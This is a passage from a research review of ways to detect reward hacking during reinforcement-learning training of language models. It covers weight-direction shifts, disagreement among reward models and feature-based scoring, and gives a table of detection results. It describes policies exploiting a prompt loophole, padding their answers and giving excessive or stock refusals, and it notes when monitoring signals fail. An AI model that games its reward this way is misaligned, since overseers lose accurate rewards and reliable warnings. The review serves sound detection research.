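Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that later experiment in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, where they also propose their own warning signal. They start from earlier evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights mostly along a few directions, which stay fairly stable during training. They argue that hacking makes the weights change in a new direction.

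For each weight matrix, the method subtracts the starting weights from the current ones and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate directions ordered by size. It then compares the largest direction at step 20 with the largest at step 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means the two are at right angles.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on maths problems in a clean run and a hacking run, with a loophole in the prompt for the hacking run. In the clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and below 0.1 in some individual layers.

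The comparison at step 80 came too late to show a warning. The hacking run's proxy reward levelled off near its maximum within about 50 steps, so the policy had already learned the hack. A useful test would compare directions every few steps to see whether they turned before the hack spread. The comparison also used only one run of each kind, which is too few to set a threshold. A policy that learned a second legitimate skill might turn in a new direction too.

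The KL coefficient was 0.001, but Deng and colleagues do not report the KL either run reached. If the policy rarely used the loophole at first and almost always did by step 50, KL could have risen clearly over the same period.

They then trained briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which the weights changed, and restricted later reinforcement learning to those directions. True reward stayed above 0.5 for two passes through the data (about 190 steps, by their batch settings), while it fell to zero in the unconstrained run. With five or ten permitted directions, they describe the policy as free of hacking only up to step 200, so the true reward results may have been recorded shortly before hacking began. With a single permitted direction, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps.

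Allowing a policy to move only in approved directions removes most of the warning signal, because the policy will then turn little even when it finds a hack within those directions.

### Disagreement among reward models

When several reward models score the same response, a wide spread in their scores suggests that at least one of them is wrong. A developer can log this spread during training without gold rewards. Many of the harmless changes that raise KL should leave the scores, and therefore their spread, unchanged.

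The evidence comes mainly from work that used ensembles as the training reward. Training on a signal can make it less useful as a warning. Coste and colleagues' variance rule kept disagreement within the ensemble low during PPO, but without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimised that reward to some extent. A developer watching disagreement would therefore have seen a nearly flat line during some of the hacking.

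Coste and colleagues also plotted KL for their PPO runs, so theirs is one of the few experiments with both KL and disagreement. But they were trying to improve the reward and did not test which of the two would have given an earlier warning.

A reward model that isn't used to train the policy avoids the problem of a signal being spoiled by optimization. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their comparisons and used only the first to train the policy. A gap between the two models' scores shows that some of the reward depends on one model's quirks, which a general measure of distance like KL does not show directly.

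Disagreement between two reward models misses errors that both share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. If the reference policy rarely wrote lists, learning to write them must have raised KL at least a little, but disagreement might not have risen at all.

### Breaking the log ratio into features

KL is an average, so it doesn't show what changed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also compare the trained policy with the original, but to find out what training rewarded. They train a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's response from a set of responses otherwise written by the original policy. In theory, the model's score for a response matches the log ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, up to a constant for each prompt. They then split the score into interpretable features, such as padding or stock refusals, and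 pick out those unusually strong in known hacks.

On three kinds of hacking, they measured how often a hacked response scored higher on these features than a normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5:

| Kind of hacking | Hacking features | Proxy reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

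The features did better than the proxy reward and better than rules written for each kind of hack, such as counting words. They need roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so they are most useful for failures that someone has already seen. Because they also require a finished policy, they cannot warn a developer during training. Beigi and colleagues did not compare the features with the plain log ratio of each response, which is the quantity KL averages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the log ratio alone would have given.
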